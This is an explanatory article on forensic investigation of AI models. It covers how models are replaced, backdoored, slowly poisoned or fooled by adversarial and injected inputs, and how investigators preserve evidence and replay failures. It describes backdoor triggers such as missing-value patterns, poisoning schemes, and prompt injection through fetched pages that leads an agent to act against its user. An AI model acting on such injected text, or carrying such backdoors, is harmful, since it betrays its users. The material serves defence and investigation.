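# Investigating AI models that were replaced, trojanized, slowly poisoned or fooled by adversarial inputs

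## What an AI model consists of and how it can be attacked

AI model forensics is the branch of digital forensics that investigates the models inside AI systems. An investigation begins when a system that used to give good answers starts to give bad ones, or does something harmful. An attacker may have replaced the model, hidden a malicious function in it, or corrupted the data it learned from, or may have left the model alone and built an input that fools it. Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022) named these four threats together in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* and imagined a hospital system that suddenly gives bad advice about surgery. Faulty software updates and changes in the outside world can produce the same symptoms without an attacker, so an investigator has to consider those too.

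Each threat affects a different part of the system, so it helps to know how a model is built before investigating what went wrong with it.

### How a model is made and run

Edwards and colleagues' example of a saved model is a program that sorts iris flowers into three species, a common beginner's exercise. The usual training data contain four measurements (the length and width of the petals and of the sepals) and a species label for each of 150 flowers. The developer chooses an architecture, the sequence of calculations that turns the four measurements into three scores, one per species. A neural network with one middle layer of ten units is enough. It has 83 adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does. They start out random and are learned in training.

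To train the network, the computer runs the flowers through it, compares the scores with the labels and boils the mistakes down to one figure, the loss L. For every weight w it then works out how L would change if w rose a little, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. After a few hundred rounds the network sorts nearly all the flowers correctly, including some that the developer held back for testing. Nobody wrote a rule such as "short petals mean *Iris setosa*". Whatever rule the network follows is spread across the 83 numbers. Because every training example contributes to L, anyone who can alter the examples can change the weights without editing the model directly. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) contrasts AI systems with ordinary software, where programmers put their knowledge of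 the subject into code. In an AI system the code is short and fairly simple, and the knowledge is in the parameters. An investigator can therefore learn only a limited amount about a misbehaving classifier from its source code.

Developers of larger models periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, during training in case the run crashes or goes wrong. When training ends, they save the model file, which usually holds both the architecture and the weights. Its format depends on the software framework: .pt or .pth for PyTorch, .h5 for Keras, .pkl for scikit-learn. Edwards and colleagues could read the names of PyTorch libraries in their iris file, along with parameters and function calls, which was enough to identify the framework. They warn against relying on a file's extension or header alone. The training data and the developer's source code are normally stored elsewhere,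 and an investigator who seizes the model file may never get them.

The owner then tests the model and releases it. That exact version is the approved model. Someone copies it to a server or a phone, or puts it behind a cloud service that receives measurements from other programs and returns a species. The deployed model is the version that was running when an incident happened, and it may differ from the approved one for innocent reasons. Engineers compress models to save memory, or rewrite parts of the system in another programming language. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, note that such rewriting can introduce errors, vulnerabilities or even backdoors. Ordinary code around the model checks and converts the inputs and filters the outputs. If an update made that code deliver inches where the network expects centimetres, the iris classifier would fail even though none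 of its weights had changed.

Models also change after release. The owner may retrain the iris classifier each month on newly submitted flowers, or install a new version of a library it depends on. The service may log the model's inputs and outputs, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that the main difficulty with such logs is often whether they exist.

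A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, goes through the same stages, but has many more weights and involves many more people. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical sequence. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and then trains it on a small set of good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to score well on those predictions. Another company may fine-tune the result (train it further for a special purpose) and build an application around it with standing instructions, a store of documents to consult and tools to operate.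 The company that notices a failure may therefore never have had a copy of the weights.

An iris classifier receives four numbers as input, while a language model receives one long text that combines the application's instructions, the user's question and any fetched documents. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security weaknesses of language model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, the same text may get a different answer the second time.

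### What each attack changes

A running model computes y = f(x; w), where x is the input, w the weights, f the code and architecture, and y the output. Training produces w from data D. An attacker can target any of these.

The most direct method is to replace both f and w. For example, an intruder with write access to the server could overwrite the iris file with a network that labels every flower *setosa*, while the service keeps the same name and address. A replaced model is a deployed model that someone substituted for the approved one. The approved model still exists somewhere, undamaged, and searching its training data would reveal no evidence of the attack.

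A trojanized model works normally most of the time but has a hidden malicious function, either as code or instructions in its files or as a backdoor in its weights. Schneider and Breitinger describe the code version with a delivery drone. The attacker adds code that checks each input for a chosen pattern, such as a particular person. If the pattern is present, the drone drops its parcel; otherwise the input passes to the original software. A backdoor adds no such check to the code. The malicious response is stored in the weights and appears only when a trigger is present, for instance an iris with a petal width of exactly 9.99 centimetres, which no real flower has. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the misbehaviour would raise suspicion, and for the same reason a backdoored model will pass an ordinary accuracy test. They use "trojan" almost interchangeably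 with "backdoor pattern". The wider sense, which also covers malicious code and instructions, suits investigators better because they have to search the files as well as the weights.

Data poisoning is an attack on D. The attacker alters training examples or adds new ones, and the developer unknowingly trains the model on them. Some attackers want to make the model worse in general, while others want it to fail on a few chosen inputs. In what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot change the labels and can only manipulate the examples themselves. Slow poisoning spreads the damage over many updates so that no single one looks abnormal. Suppose someone submits five mislabelled flowers to the iris service every month, all of them near the border between two species. Each retraining shifts the border a little. After a year, the classifier gets a whole class of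 flowers wrong, and the failure cannot be traced to any single update. Drift, a change in the incoming data or in the model's performance that no attacker caused, can look much the same from outside. For example, users in another region may begin to send in flowers of a slightly different build.

The remaining target is the input, x. An adversarial input is built to make an unaltered model give a wrong output, often through changes too small for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered stop signs that image classifiers took for speed limit signs. For language models, an important variant is injected text, which an outsider places in the model's input to steer its output, for example by putting it in a web page that the chatbot will fetch. If injected text sits in the application's document store, it can spoil answers for weeks, much as poisoned training data would, but the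 model's weights don't change and deleting the document removes the cause.

The threats overlap in other ways. Poisoned data can create a backdoor. If an attacker adds enough flowers with the odd petal width and the wrong label, training will write the response into the weights. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this attack takes two acts, corrupting the training data and later supplying an input with the trigger. Its traces may therefore lie in the dataset, the weights and the input log. A replacement model can also be trojanized, and a careful attacker would prefer that, since a copy of the approved model with a backdoor added behaves like the original until the trigger arrives. So an investigator has to establish what state the model is in and, separately, how it got there. Finding a backdoor does not show whether someone poisoned the data, edited the weights or swapped the file,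 and those acts may point to different people.

### What forensics adds to prevention and monitoring

Security engineers try to keep attackers out, and operators watch dashboards for signs of trouble. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish forensics by three features: it takes place after the incident, its findings must withstand an outside challenge, and the investigator can seldom access the whole system. Because the findings may be challenged, an investigator will want to copy the failing iris classifier's file and record who made the copy before an engineer restores last month's version.

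This attitude comes from older kinds of digital forensics. NIST's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques* defines digital forensics as applying science to identify, collect, examine and analyse data while preserving their integrity and keeping a strict chain of custody. Edwards and colleagues use the same definition.

Investigators rely largely on hashes to check that a model file has not changed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters whatever the file's size. If an investigator hashes a seized model file and an opposing expert gets the same hash a year later, the file and all its weights are unchanged, though someone may have tampered with them before the first hash was computed. If the hashes differ, the comparison does not show what changed or whether it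 matters, since merely saving a model again can alter the file.

Under NIST's glossary definition, a chain of custody documents each person who handled the evidence, the date and time it was collected or transferred, and why it was transferred. Without this record, a hash is weak evidence because nobody can say who computed it or what happened to the file beforehand.

Edwards and colleagues list five principles that make digital evidence sound, which they take from a 2020 article by Jeong on AI crime and forensics:

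1. Authenticity: the investigator can prove that the data did not change during collection and analysis, or that any necessary changes were minimal.
2. Error: the investigator documents all known errors in the process.
3. Reliability: every procedure appears in the published literature and has the acceptance of the scientific community.
4. Reproducibility: a procedure gives consistent results each time someone performs it on the data.
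5. Experience: everyone who handles the data has enough experience or knowledge to do so.

For a seized laptop these are demanding but familiar. AI systems make at least two of them, reproducibility and reliability, harder to meet. The iris classifier's results are fairly easy to reproduce, because the same flower and the same weights give the same species. With a language model, a replay (running a logged input again on a preserved model to see whether the bad output recurs) can fail because of random word choice, a changed document store or an unannounced update by the provider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to preserve the model together with its settings and surroundings, and to state their conclusions with suitable uncertainty. Reliability is harder to achieve through care alone. According to Staeves and colleagues, nobody has evaluated the forensic value of the tools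 that explain a model's decisions, and the results of these tools carry an uncertainty of unknown size. US federal courts consider these questions under the Daubert standard, which covers whether others can test a method, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether the relevant scientists accept it.

### Where the field came from

*Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) proposed AI forensics as a discipline for collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. Baggili and Behzadan argued that AI was spreading into critical uses faster than safety research could keep up, so failures would become more frequent, and police and insurers would want to know whether someone had caused them on purpose and who was liable. They outlined four branches of the field. The first covers training, including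 the dataset and its history of changes. The second covers the underlying hardware and software, where even a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. The third covers the application and its usage logs, and the fourth covers the model itself. The work is a position paper without experiments, and it also criticised the lack of collaboration between AI safety researchers and forensic scientists.

Edwards, Baggili and colleagues presented work on the model branch at a conference in 2021 and published it in 2022. Their most distinctive proposal was "model ballistics", a term Baggili and Behzadan had already used for identifying a suspicious model's type and makers. The term is an analogy with firearms, where marks on a bullet can be traced to a gun. An investigator would give a model various inputs and study the outputs to build a fingerprint. Edwards and colleagues hoped to learn who created the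 model, which framework, tools and datasets they used, what they intended, and whether the model's behaviour matched that intention.

Model ballistics is still more a programme than a method, and its aims differ in difficulty. Investigators can often read the framework from the model file, as with the iris classifier. The creator is harder to identify, because existing attribution methods compare programmers' habits in source code, and Edwards and colleagues note that a model file preserves none of the programmer's code. Intention is even harder to establish. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether a property was deliberate or arose by accident in training.

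The scheme also predates the wide deployment of large language models, and frameworks from 2026 try to extend it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun still find the 2019 map useful but object that it centres on the model and gives little coverage to serving software, document stores or the recorded actions of AI agents. In their example, a financial firm's assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The possible causes include poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the document store, an injected prompt, a model update and a weak permission check on the transaction tool. An investigator who examined only the weights would miss most of these. Dehghantanha and Homayoun organize investigations by how much of the system the investigator can access, and they add the possibility that a model working as intended caused harm without any attack. They offer the framework as a starting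 point, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

Staeves and colleagues criticize the original definition because a chatbot that helped someone plan a crime may hold vital evidence without having failed. They sort evidence by the stage of the system's life that produces it, from planning and data acquisition to deployment and use, and check the older branches against those stages. None of the branches falls under deployment, even though they place the swapping of one model for another at that stage. They judge that established techniques can detect such a swap, but that questions about a model's purpose need techniques that do not exist yet. They tried the scheme on a single case, the US inquiry into a 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car.

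Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, add a problem that the 2019 paper hardly covered. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the gap between what the agent did and what its user requested, knew or intended. An agent with access to a mailbox may send a damaging message because the user asked for it, because a web page it fetched contained injected text, or because its weights contain a backdoor. The mail server's record could look the same in all three cases.

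## Listing the possible causes and the traces each would leave

In Edwards and colleagues' case study, an imaginary hospital uses a classifier to recommend microsurgery, radiosurgery or observation based on a patient's age, symptoms, quality of life, test results and medical history. For a while it helps the staff make good decisions. Then its recommendations suddenly become bad, several patients die, and the hospital hires a digital forensic investigator.

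Edwards and colleagues give the investigator six hypotheses. Three involve malice: someone replaced the whole model, someone gradually poisoned it, or it was malicious from the start and the malicious part lay dormant. The other three involve no attacker. A library update may have broken something, or a recent code change may have damaged the preprocessing, which turns a patient's record into the numbers the model expects. The developers may also have added new features (further items of patient information) that made the model less accurate.

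The list needs three additions. First, someone could have altered patients' records to fool a sound model. Edwards and colleagues mention this as something to test for but leave it out of their six. Second, the patient population may have changed, which would be drift. Third is the null hypothesis of Dehghantanha and Homayoun, that a sound model made mistakes. A hospital that treats enough patients will eventually see deaths after bad advice, even if the model does as well as it did in testing.

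Investigators benefit from listing every possible cause before they examine anything. A hospital server's logs contain many downloads and logins, so an investigator who looks only for signs of a replaced model will probably find some, even if the model was never replaced.

### What to expect from each cause

Edwards and colleagues suggest that the investigator first find out where the model runs, who has access to it and to its host, what kind of cloud service is involved (if any), and whether the host has its security updates. The answers determine which of the following traces the investigator can obtain.

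| Cause | Onset | Model file | Training data | Logs and host | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | Sudden; only on certain inputs if the replacement has a backdoor | Hash differs from the approved model's | Original data unchanged | Download or copy command, new file date, unfamiliar login | The running model matches a trusted hash of the approved one |
| Slow poisoning | Gradual | New hash after each retraining, with small shifts in the weights | Wrong or odd records spread over many updates | Normal retraining jobs; bad records may share a sender | No retraining between the good period and the failures |
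| Trojanized from the start | Only on certain inputs; seems sudden when the trigger first arrives | Hash matches; hidden code or a backdoor inside | Perhaps records with the trigger and a wrong label | Failing inputs share an unusual feature | Failures on ordinary inputs with nothing in common |
| Library update | Sudden, at the update | Hash matches | Unchanged | New library version shortly before the first failure | Failures continue with the old library |
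| Faulty preprocessing | Sudden, often for one source of data | Hash matches | Unchanged | Recent code change; the model's inputs disagree with the source records | The model receives the same numbers as before |
| New features | Sudden, at the release | New hash with an authorized release | New columns | Release notes and test results | The previous version fails on the same patients |
| Drift | Usually gradual | Hash matches | Unchanged, but unlike recent patients | Averages and proportions in the inputs move | Failures on patients typical of the training data |
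| Adversarial input | Only on certain inputs, at any time | Hash matches | Unchanged | Small, odd alterations in the logged inputs | Logged inputs agree with untouched source records |
| Ordinary error | Scattered, from the first day | Hash matches | Perhaps few similar cases | Nothing unusual | An error rate well above the tested one |

The onset of abnormal behaviour is usually the easiest of these to establish. Staeves and colleagues judge that established forensic methods can date it from test results, audits, user feedback, backups and version histories. They advise starting with such records and often leaving the model itself until last, since no reliable method exists for analysing it. They also warn against searching only the stage where the crime seems to have happened, because it may have left traces in any other stage.

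A failure that seems sudden can mislead, though, because people notice decisions and not the scores behind them. Suppose the classifier recommends surgery whenever its score is above 0.50. A series of poisoned monthly updates might raise the score for one type of patient from 0.38 to 0.42, 0.46, 0.49 and then 0.53 (the numbers are invented). The staff would see four months of good advice followed by a sudden failure. If the hospital logged the scores, the investigator could see the gradual rise.

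Comparing hashes quickly narrows the list of causes. Edwards and colleagues recommend keeping the hashes of approved models in an offline, read-only database and regularly comparing the active models with them. A mismatch points to a replacement, a retraining or a new release, and the investigator then has to find out who changed the file and whether they had permission. The system logs may contain a download command, such as "wget" or "git clone", that shows where a replacement came from, and the online repository may hold its source code. Engineers use these commands every day, so a command is relevant only if its time and the downloaded file match the replacement.

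### Causes without an attacker

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports a real failure of the harmless kind. Researchers ran a commercial breast-screening model called Mia on three years of past mammograms from a Scottish screening service. The model scores each set of images, and a score above a threshold means the woman should return for further tests. With a threshold fitted to the site, the model would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month. On later images, it would have recalled between 23.8% and 38.6%, although nobody had updated the model.

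The image headers, which record how a machine produced each image, showed that the jump on each X-ray unit coincided with an upgrade of that unit's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Four of the five units received the upgrade, on different dates, which makes a coincidence or a single intrusion unlikely. The first human reader's monthly recall rate was 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it, which suggests that the women had not changed much either. The vendor then set a separate threshold for each software version. A hash of the model file would have matched throughout, and a search of the model's training data would not have found the cause.

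Such changes are common. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected header data from 498 UK machines. They found seven models, each with two to seven versions of the image-acquisition software in use, and some sites had their own image-processing settings. Manufacturers store the processing settings in different parts of the header, so an investigator who wants to rule out this cause at a hospital has to know where each machine stores them.

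Drift can appear as soon as a model goes into use. When Google tried its mammography model at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that the model needed a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

Accidental faults can also overlap. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes server problems that degraded the answers of its Claude language models in August and September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong group of servers, and a user who had reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again. Separately, a misconfiguration caused errors during token generation. InfoQ (2025) reports that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour, and that because three bugs were mixed together, users'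 complaints did not point to a single cause. To an outside observer, a fault that repeatedly affects the same users could easily look like an attack on them. Sorting the failures by server, date and user before comparing them with the table can separate causes that would otherwise be hard to tell apart.

"Harmless" here means only that nobody attacked the system. Staeves and colleagues count deliberate neglect, such as inadequate testing or ignoring known drift, as a possible crime.

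### The replay test

Logs may be missing, and an intruder may have edited them. A replay offers a way to test the causes by experiment. The investigator runs a failing input, and a cleaned version of it, on both the deployed and the approved model:

1. Take several failing inputs from the log, along with some that the model handled correctly. Use the exact numbers that entered the model, and keep the source records too.
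2. Set up copies of both models away from the live system, after preserving the originals. Give both copies the library versions and settings that were in use during the incident.
3. Run the failing inputs on the deployed model. If the failure does not recur, find out why before going further.
4. Run the same inputs on the approved model.
5. Clean the inputs, by removing or restoring whatever looks suspicious, and run them again on both models.
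6. Clean the correctly handled inputs in the same way, to learn how often the cleaning itself changes an answer.
7. If both models fail, repeat the test with the libraries that were in use when the owner approved the model.

The main comparison should run both models with the same libraries. If the approved model ran with its old libraries and the deployed model with the new ones, a faulty library update would look like a replaced model. New features make this harder because an older model cannot take the extra columns as input and needs its original preprocessing.

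| Deployed model, failing input | Approved model, failing input | After cleaning | Suggests | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Deployed still wrong | A general change in the model: replacement, poisoning or a bad release | Whether anyone meant harm, and how the change got in |
| Wrong | Right | Deployed now right | A backdoor added after approval, or an adversarial input that fools only the newer version | Whether the suspicious feature works on other inputs |
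| Wrong | Wrong | Both right | An adversarial input, or a backdoor there from the start | Whether faulty preprocessing damaged the input and cleaning merely repaired it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both still wrong | Ordinary error, drift, a faulty library, or poisoning before approval | Whether the cleaning missed a trigger |
| Right | Right | Not needed | A fault outside the saved model, such as a server problem | Whether chance or a different model in memory explains the incident |

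The result depends on how well the input is cleaned. For images, *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) blurs the picture to break up any trigger, then uses an image generator to restore the detail, guided by a description of the original. The paper tests this on five kinds of backdoor. On a set of traffic-sign images, the attacks' average success rate fell from almost 100% to 2.35%, and about 86% of the triggered images went back to the correct label. But accuracy on images without a trigger fell from about 98% to 91%, so the cleaning changed the model's answer for at least 7 in every 100 of those images.

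Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, replace one region of an image at a time with plausible filler and see whether the answer changes. They caution that a changed answer does not necessarily reveal a trigger, since the region may have contained real evidence, such as the head in a picture of a dog, so they leave out regions larger than a quarter of the image. Their method also struggles with triggers that vary from one image to the next. On a standard set of small photographs, such attacks still succeeded 16.34% of the time after cleaning, compared with 3.30% for a simple fixed patch. An input that still fails after cleaning may therefore contain a trigger.

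If cleaning cures both models, the investigator can test the suspicious feature by copying it into other inputs. A backdoor trigger is meant to work on any input, whereas an attacker usually fits an adversarial change to a single one, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning (2020)*. The distinction is imperfect because some adversarial changes work on many inputs and some backdoors use a different trigger for each input. A general detector of suspicious inputs won't tell the two attacks apart either. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods? (2020)* found them similar enough that methods designed to detect adversarial inputs also detect inputs with backdoor triggers.

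### The test applied to the hospital

The numbers in this example are invented. A panel of surgeons identifies 40 patients for whom the classifier wrongly recommended surgery in March, and the investigator adds 40 patients it handled correctly. The deployed model repeats its mistake on all 40 of the first group. The approved model gets 38 of them wrong, so replacing or poisoning the model after approval can explain few of these errors.

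The blood-clotting result and the field for previous operations are blank in all the failing records. When the investigator fills in the true values from the paper charts, each model gets only 3 of the 40 wrong. Filling in other blank fields for the correctly handled patients changes just 2 answers out of 40, so filling in blanks does not by itself explain the recovery. The pattern fits an adversarial input or a backdoor that was there from the start.

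Next, the investigator deletes the same two fields from the 40 correctly handled records. Both models switch to recommending surgery for 35 of them, which favours a backdoor. The trigger is realistic, since *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on models of hospital records that uses a pattern of missing values as its trigger.

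There may be an innocent explanation. Perhaps emergency staff used to skip those two fields for patients who went straight to the operating theatre, and the model learned to associate blanks with surgery. Investigators cannot distinguish this from a backdoor by replay, since the weights respond to the blanks in the same way. They might be able to do so from the training data. Records of real emergency patients would support the innocent explanation, while records with blank fields and false surgery labels would support poisoning.

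If the approved model already had the flaw, the investigator must also explain why the failures began in March. A new intake form may have stopped sending the two fields, or someone may have deleted them on purpose. The investigator can use the date of the first failures to establish when the blanks arrived, but not when the model learned to respond to them.

Now suppose the approved model had got 37 of the 40 failing records right, while the deployed model still got 39 wrong after cleaning. The investigator would then examine the model file and its history. Testing every version saved between the two on the same records would show whether the errors appeared all at once or built up over several updates.

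### When replay misleads

Random outputs can make identical models look different. Suppose a hospital chatbot gives a particular harmful answer in 30% of its runs. If the investigator runs two identical copies once each, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the deployed copy fails and the approved copy passes. Repeated runs make such a misleading result less likely. If the approved copy had the same 30% failure rate, its chance of passing 20 runs in a row would be less than one in a thousand. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, also helps if the investigator controls it. A customer testing a cloud service can't set the seed, and in a case like Anthropic's might repeat a question many times on a healthy server without ever reaching the faulty one.

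Changed preprocessing can be mistaken for an adversarial input. Suppose an update swaps two columns, so the surgery classifier reads a patient's age as a test result. Both models then fail on the logged numbers but work on input rebuilt from the patient's record, as they would with an adversarial input. An investigator who starts from the record and uses preprocessing that engineers have since repaired won't see the failure at all. Comparing the record with the numbers that reached the model reveals the swap. Edwards and colleagues also suggest having experts check computer-generated explanations of the model's decisions. If the explanations make no medical sense, the investigator should check the data input and feature extraction. Even this would have missed the mammography fault, because the X-ray units changed the images before the hospital stored them.

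An investigator without the model's weights can replay only part of the system. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case about a financial firm, investigators find that a suspicious entry in the document store does not by itself reproduce the assistant's bad advice. This suggests that the entry was not the only cause, but the firm still needs the model's provider to link the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data.

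The most serious problem with comparing the deployed model to the approved one is that the approved model may already have been compromised. In that case, matching hashes and identical answers show only that nothing relevant changed after approval. The owner's tests offer little reassurance, since a dormant backdoor would have passed them. A better reference would be a version from before the suspected tampering, or a model trained separately on data that the attacker could not have reached. If neither exists, the investigator has to examine the approved model for tampering too.

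## Preserving the evidence and recovering the running model

To replay a failure, investigators need the deployed model, the inputs it failed on and the settings in force at the time, and ordinary repairs can destroy all of these. Suppose the hospital's engineers restart the server and restore last month's classifier within an hour of the first complaint. The restart clears the server's memory, and the restored file may overwrite the one that misbehaved. The hospital could protect patients just as quickly by sending their cases back to the surgeons, and it could leave the server on until an investigator has copied it.

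The hospital owns its server, but a company that rents a chatbot from another firm cannot copy the model. An investigator should therefore begin by finding out who holds each piece of evidence.

### Who can reach the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights, training data, checkpoints and training settings. Grey-box access covers only the deployment's logs and settings, which for a language model include its standing instructions, its document store and the records of any tools it used. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. In real cases, an investigator's access often doesn't match any of these levels exactly. They may obtain the weights without the training data, or the logs without the standing instructions.

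In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented example of the financial assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, three parties investigate the same incident. The model's provider has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The financial firm has grey-box access and can reconstruct what the assistant read and did, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator with black-box access can show that the assistant repeatedly gave harmful advice, but not whether the cause lay in the weights or in the input. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The confidence levels in this example are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's judgement, not measurements.

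The version name would not help the regulator much, because a provider can change the model or its settings without changing the name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. They list its absence as a gap in the field. Another gap is that providers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence. For now, an investigator with only black-box access can save every exchange with its time and reported version, and immediately ask the provider to keep a copy of the model that was running.

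### What to copy first

RFC 3227, a guide to collecting evidence from computers, advises investigators to start with whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply the same principle to AI systems and arrive at nine steps:

| Step | Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the accelerator, the chip (usually a GPU) that does the model's calculations | New calculations may overwrite it within a single request |
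| 2 | The full text that a language model received, including instructions and fetched documents | Usually vanishes with the request unless the server logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only a recording that was already running will catch it |
| 4 | The server's main memory | Until a restart, though parts of it change constantly |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Usually easy to copy, if anyone kept them |
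| 6 | The document store | Changes whenever someone adds, removes or re-indexes documents |
| 7 | Records of an agent's actions, and its saved memory | Lasts if the software saved it |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | Fairly stable, but only their holder can copy them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | The most stable, and usually in the original developer's hands |

An investigator collects the items in the order listed, skipping any that can't be accessed. At the hospital, the investigator copies the server's memory first, then its logs, then the model file. This order holds even if the model file looks like the most useful item, because the file will probably still be there tomorrow.

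Memory also needs more careful documentation than a disk, because its contents keep changing and nobody can copy the same memory twice. The copying program changes the memory too, by taking up some of it. The investigator should therefore hash the copy as soon as it is complete and record the tool, the time and any changes the copying made.

A company harmed by an incident often lacks the evidence that best explains it. Training data can reveal poisoning and weights can reveal a backdoor, and both may survive for months, but the provider usually has them. The company has logs and a document store at best. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion". The company then depends on a provider that may itself be liable. A hospital that trained its own classifier avoids this problem, and one that bought a classifier could reduce it by requiring access to the evidence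 in its contract.

This order, like the rest of the framework, has not been tested on a set of real investigations. Parts of the workflow, especially black-box preservation, also rely on methods that are still immature.

### What to copy for each threat

The order of volatility says little about which items matter in a given case. Staeves and colleagues provide a more detailed catalogue, arranged by seven stages in a system's life: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into a larger system, deployment, and use. They also judge, for each question an investigator might ask, whether established forensic methods can answer it from the artifacts. Regrouped by suspected cause, the most relevant entries are these:

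| Suspected cause | What to copy | Do established methods suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | The packaged software and model, before and after transfer to the server; deployment scripts; hosting agreements | Yes |
| Trojanized model | The model file; its code, including any rewritten parts; the base model behind it; checkpoints | No, if the question is what the model or software is for |
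| Data poisoning, fast or slow | Raw, partly prepared and finished training data; preparation scripts; labelling records; access logs; checkpoints | Partly: finding altered data needs adapted methods, and predicting its effect on the model needs new ones |
| Adversarial input or injected text | Inputs, including sensor data; outputs; intermediate text that users never see; tool records; document stores; caches | Yes for what the system did; no for linking an action to the input that caused it |
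| Faulty update, preprocessing error or drift | Version history, backups, configuration files, test results, monitoring records, user feedback | Yes, for dating the first abnormal behaviour |

Copies of the same item from different places can be more useful than one good copy. Staeves and colleagues note that the company that sends out a model and the one that receives it may both have the deployment files, and a difference between the two sets can be essential evidence. If the hospital's file differs from the one its supplier shipped, the change happened during or after delivery. Investigators can narrow down the source of a poisoning in the same way, by comparing data from different stages of preparation. If the raw records are clean and the labelled ones are not, they can concentrate on the people and programs that handled the data in between.

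Outside companies may have useful records too. An advertiser or data broker may still have data that an AI system collected about its users, even if the system's owner has deleted it. Hosting companies usually keep usage and billing records, which may be the only evidence available if investigators can't get access to the model. A sudden rise in the bill might show when an attack began, but not what the attacker sent.

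An investigator can find out where a program leaves traces by installing it on a clean machine. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) does this for three programs that run language models on a personal computer: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. The researchers copied the whole disk of a clean virtual machine, installed the software, downloaded models and copied the disk again. Differences between the two copies pointed to files the software had created or changed. The researchers also captured the computer's memory during chats, using LiME on Linux and WinPmem on Windows, because a prompt may never be written to disk.

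Staeves and colleagues tried their catalogue on the Uber case, in which the car hit a pedestrian. The public file of the US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry, HWY18MH010, has 44 items. They found 30 AI-related artifacts in it, all of which fitted categories in the catalogue. Twenty were policies and procedures, such as the rules on when the safety driver could engage the automated system, the driver training, and the policies on phone use and fatigue. Only four recorded what the system received or produced on the road: sensor measurements, captured video and sensor data, a table of the system's classifications and predictions, and an account of when it identified the pedestrian. The 30 artifacts included no weights or training data.

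The investigators still established the responsibility of both the company and the driver, which supports the advice to begin with ordinary documents. But the case is an easy test of the catalogue, because the categories are broad and Staeves and colleagues admit that some of the artifacts, such as the seat-belt policy, are only loosely connected to the AI system. The inquiry also concerned responsibility for a crash, not tampering, so it offers little guidance on what investigators would need to prove that someone had replaced or poisoned a model.

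### Records that must exist before the incident

Much of what the tables list will be missing unless someone decided to keep it beforehand. Four kinds of records matter most.

The owner needs logs of exactly what entered the model. For the surgery classifier, the logs need to include the patient's original record, the numbers after preprocessing, the time, the score and the recommendation. For a language model, they need to include the whole assembled text, with the standing instructions and fetched documents, and the settings that control random word choice. A log of only the user's question would miss text injected from a web page. Such logs contain personal information, so the owner has to limit who can read them and how long to keep them. EU law will require automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, but there is no such requirement for many other systems.

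An owner who retrains a model should save each batch of new data separately and label it with its date, its source and the update that used it. If the iris service adds each month's submissions to one file, an investigator cannot easily remove the March submissions and retrain the model.

Checkpoints from before and after each update let the investigator run the same failing inputs through successive versions of the model. Developers are tempted to delete them because they take up space. A language model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, needs 16 gigabytes, so a year of weekly checkpoints would fill about 830 gigabytes. Most companies can afford that, but a model 100 times larger would need 83 terabytes. An owner who cannot keep everything could delete some of the older checkpoints, though the investigator could then date old changes less precisely.

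Every logged output needs a version identifier that can be traced to the exact weights, libraries and preprocessing code that produced it. Services often run an old and a new version side by side during a release, and without identifiers an investigator cannot tell which version gave a particular answer. The mammography researchers would have found the sudden rise in recalls much harder to explain if the image headers had not included the software version.

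### Why a stored copy may be out of date

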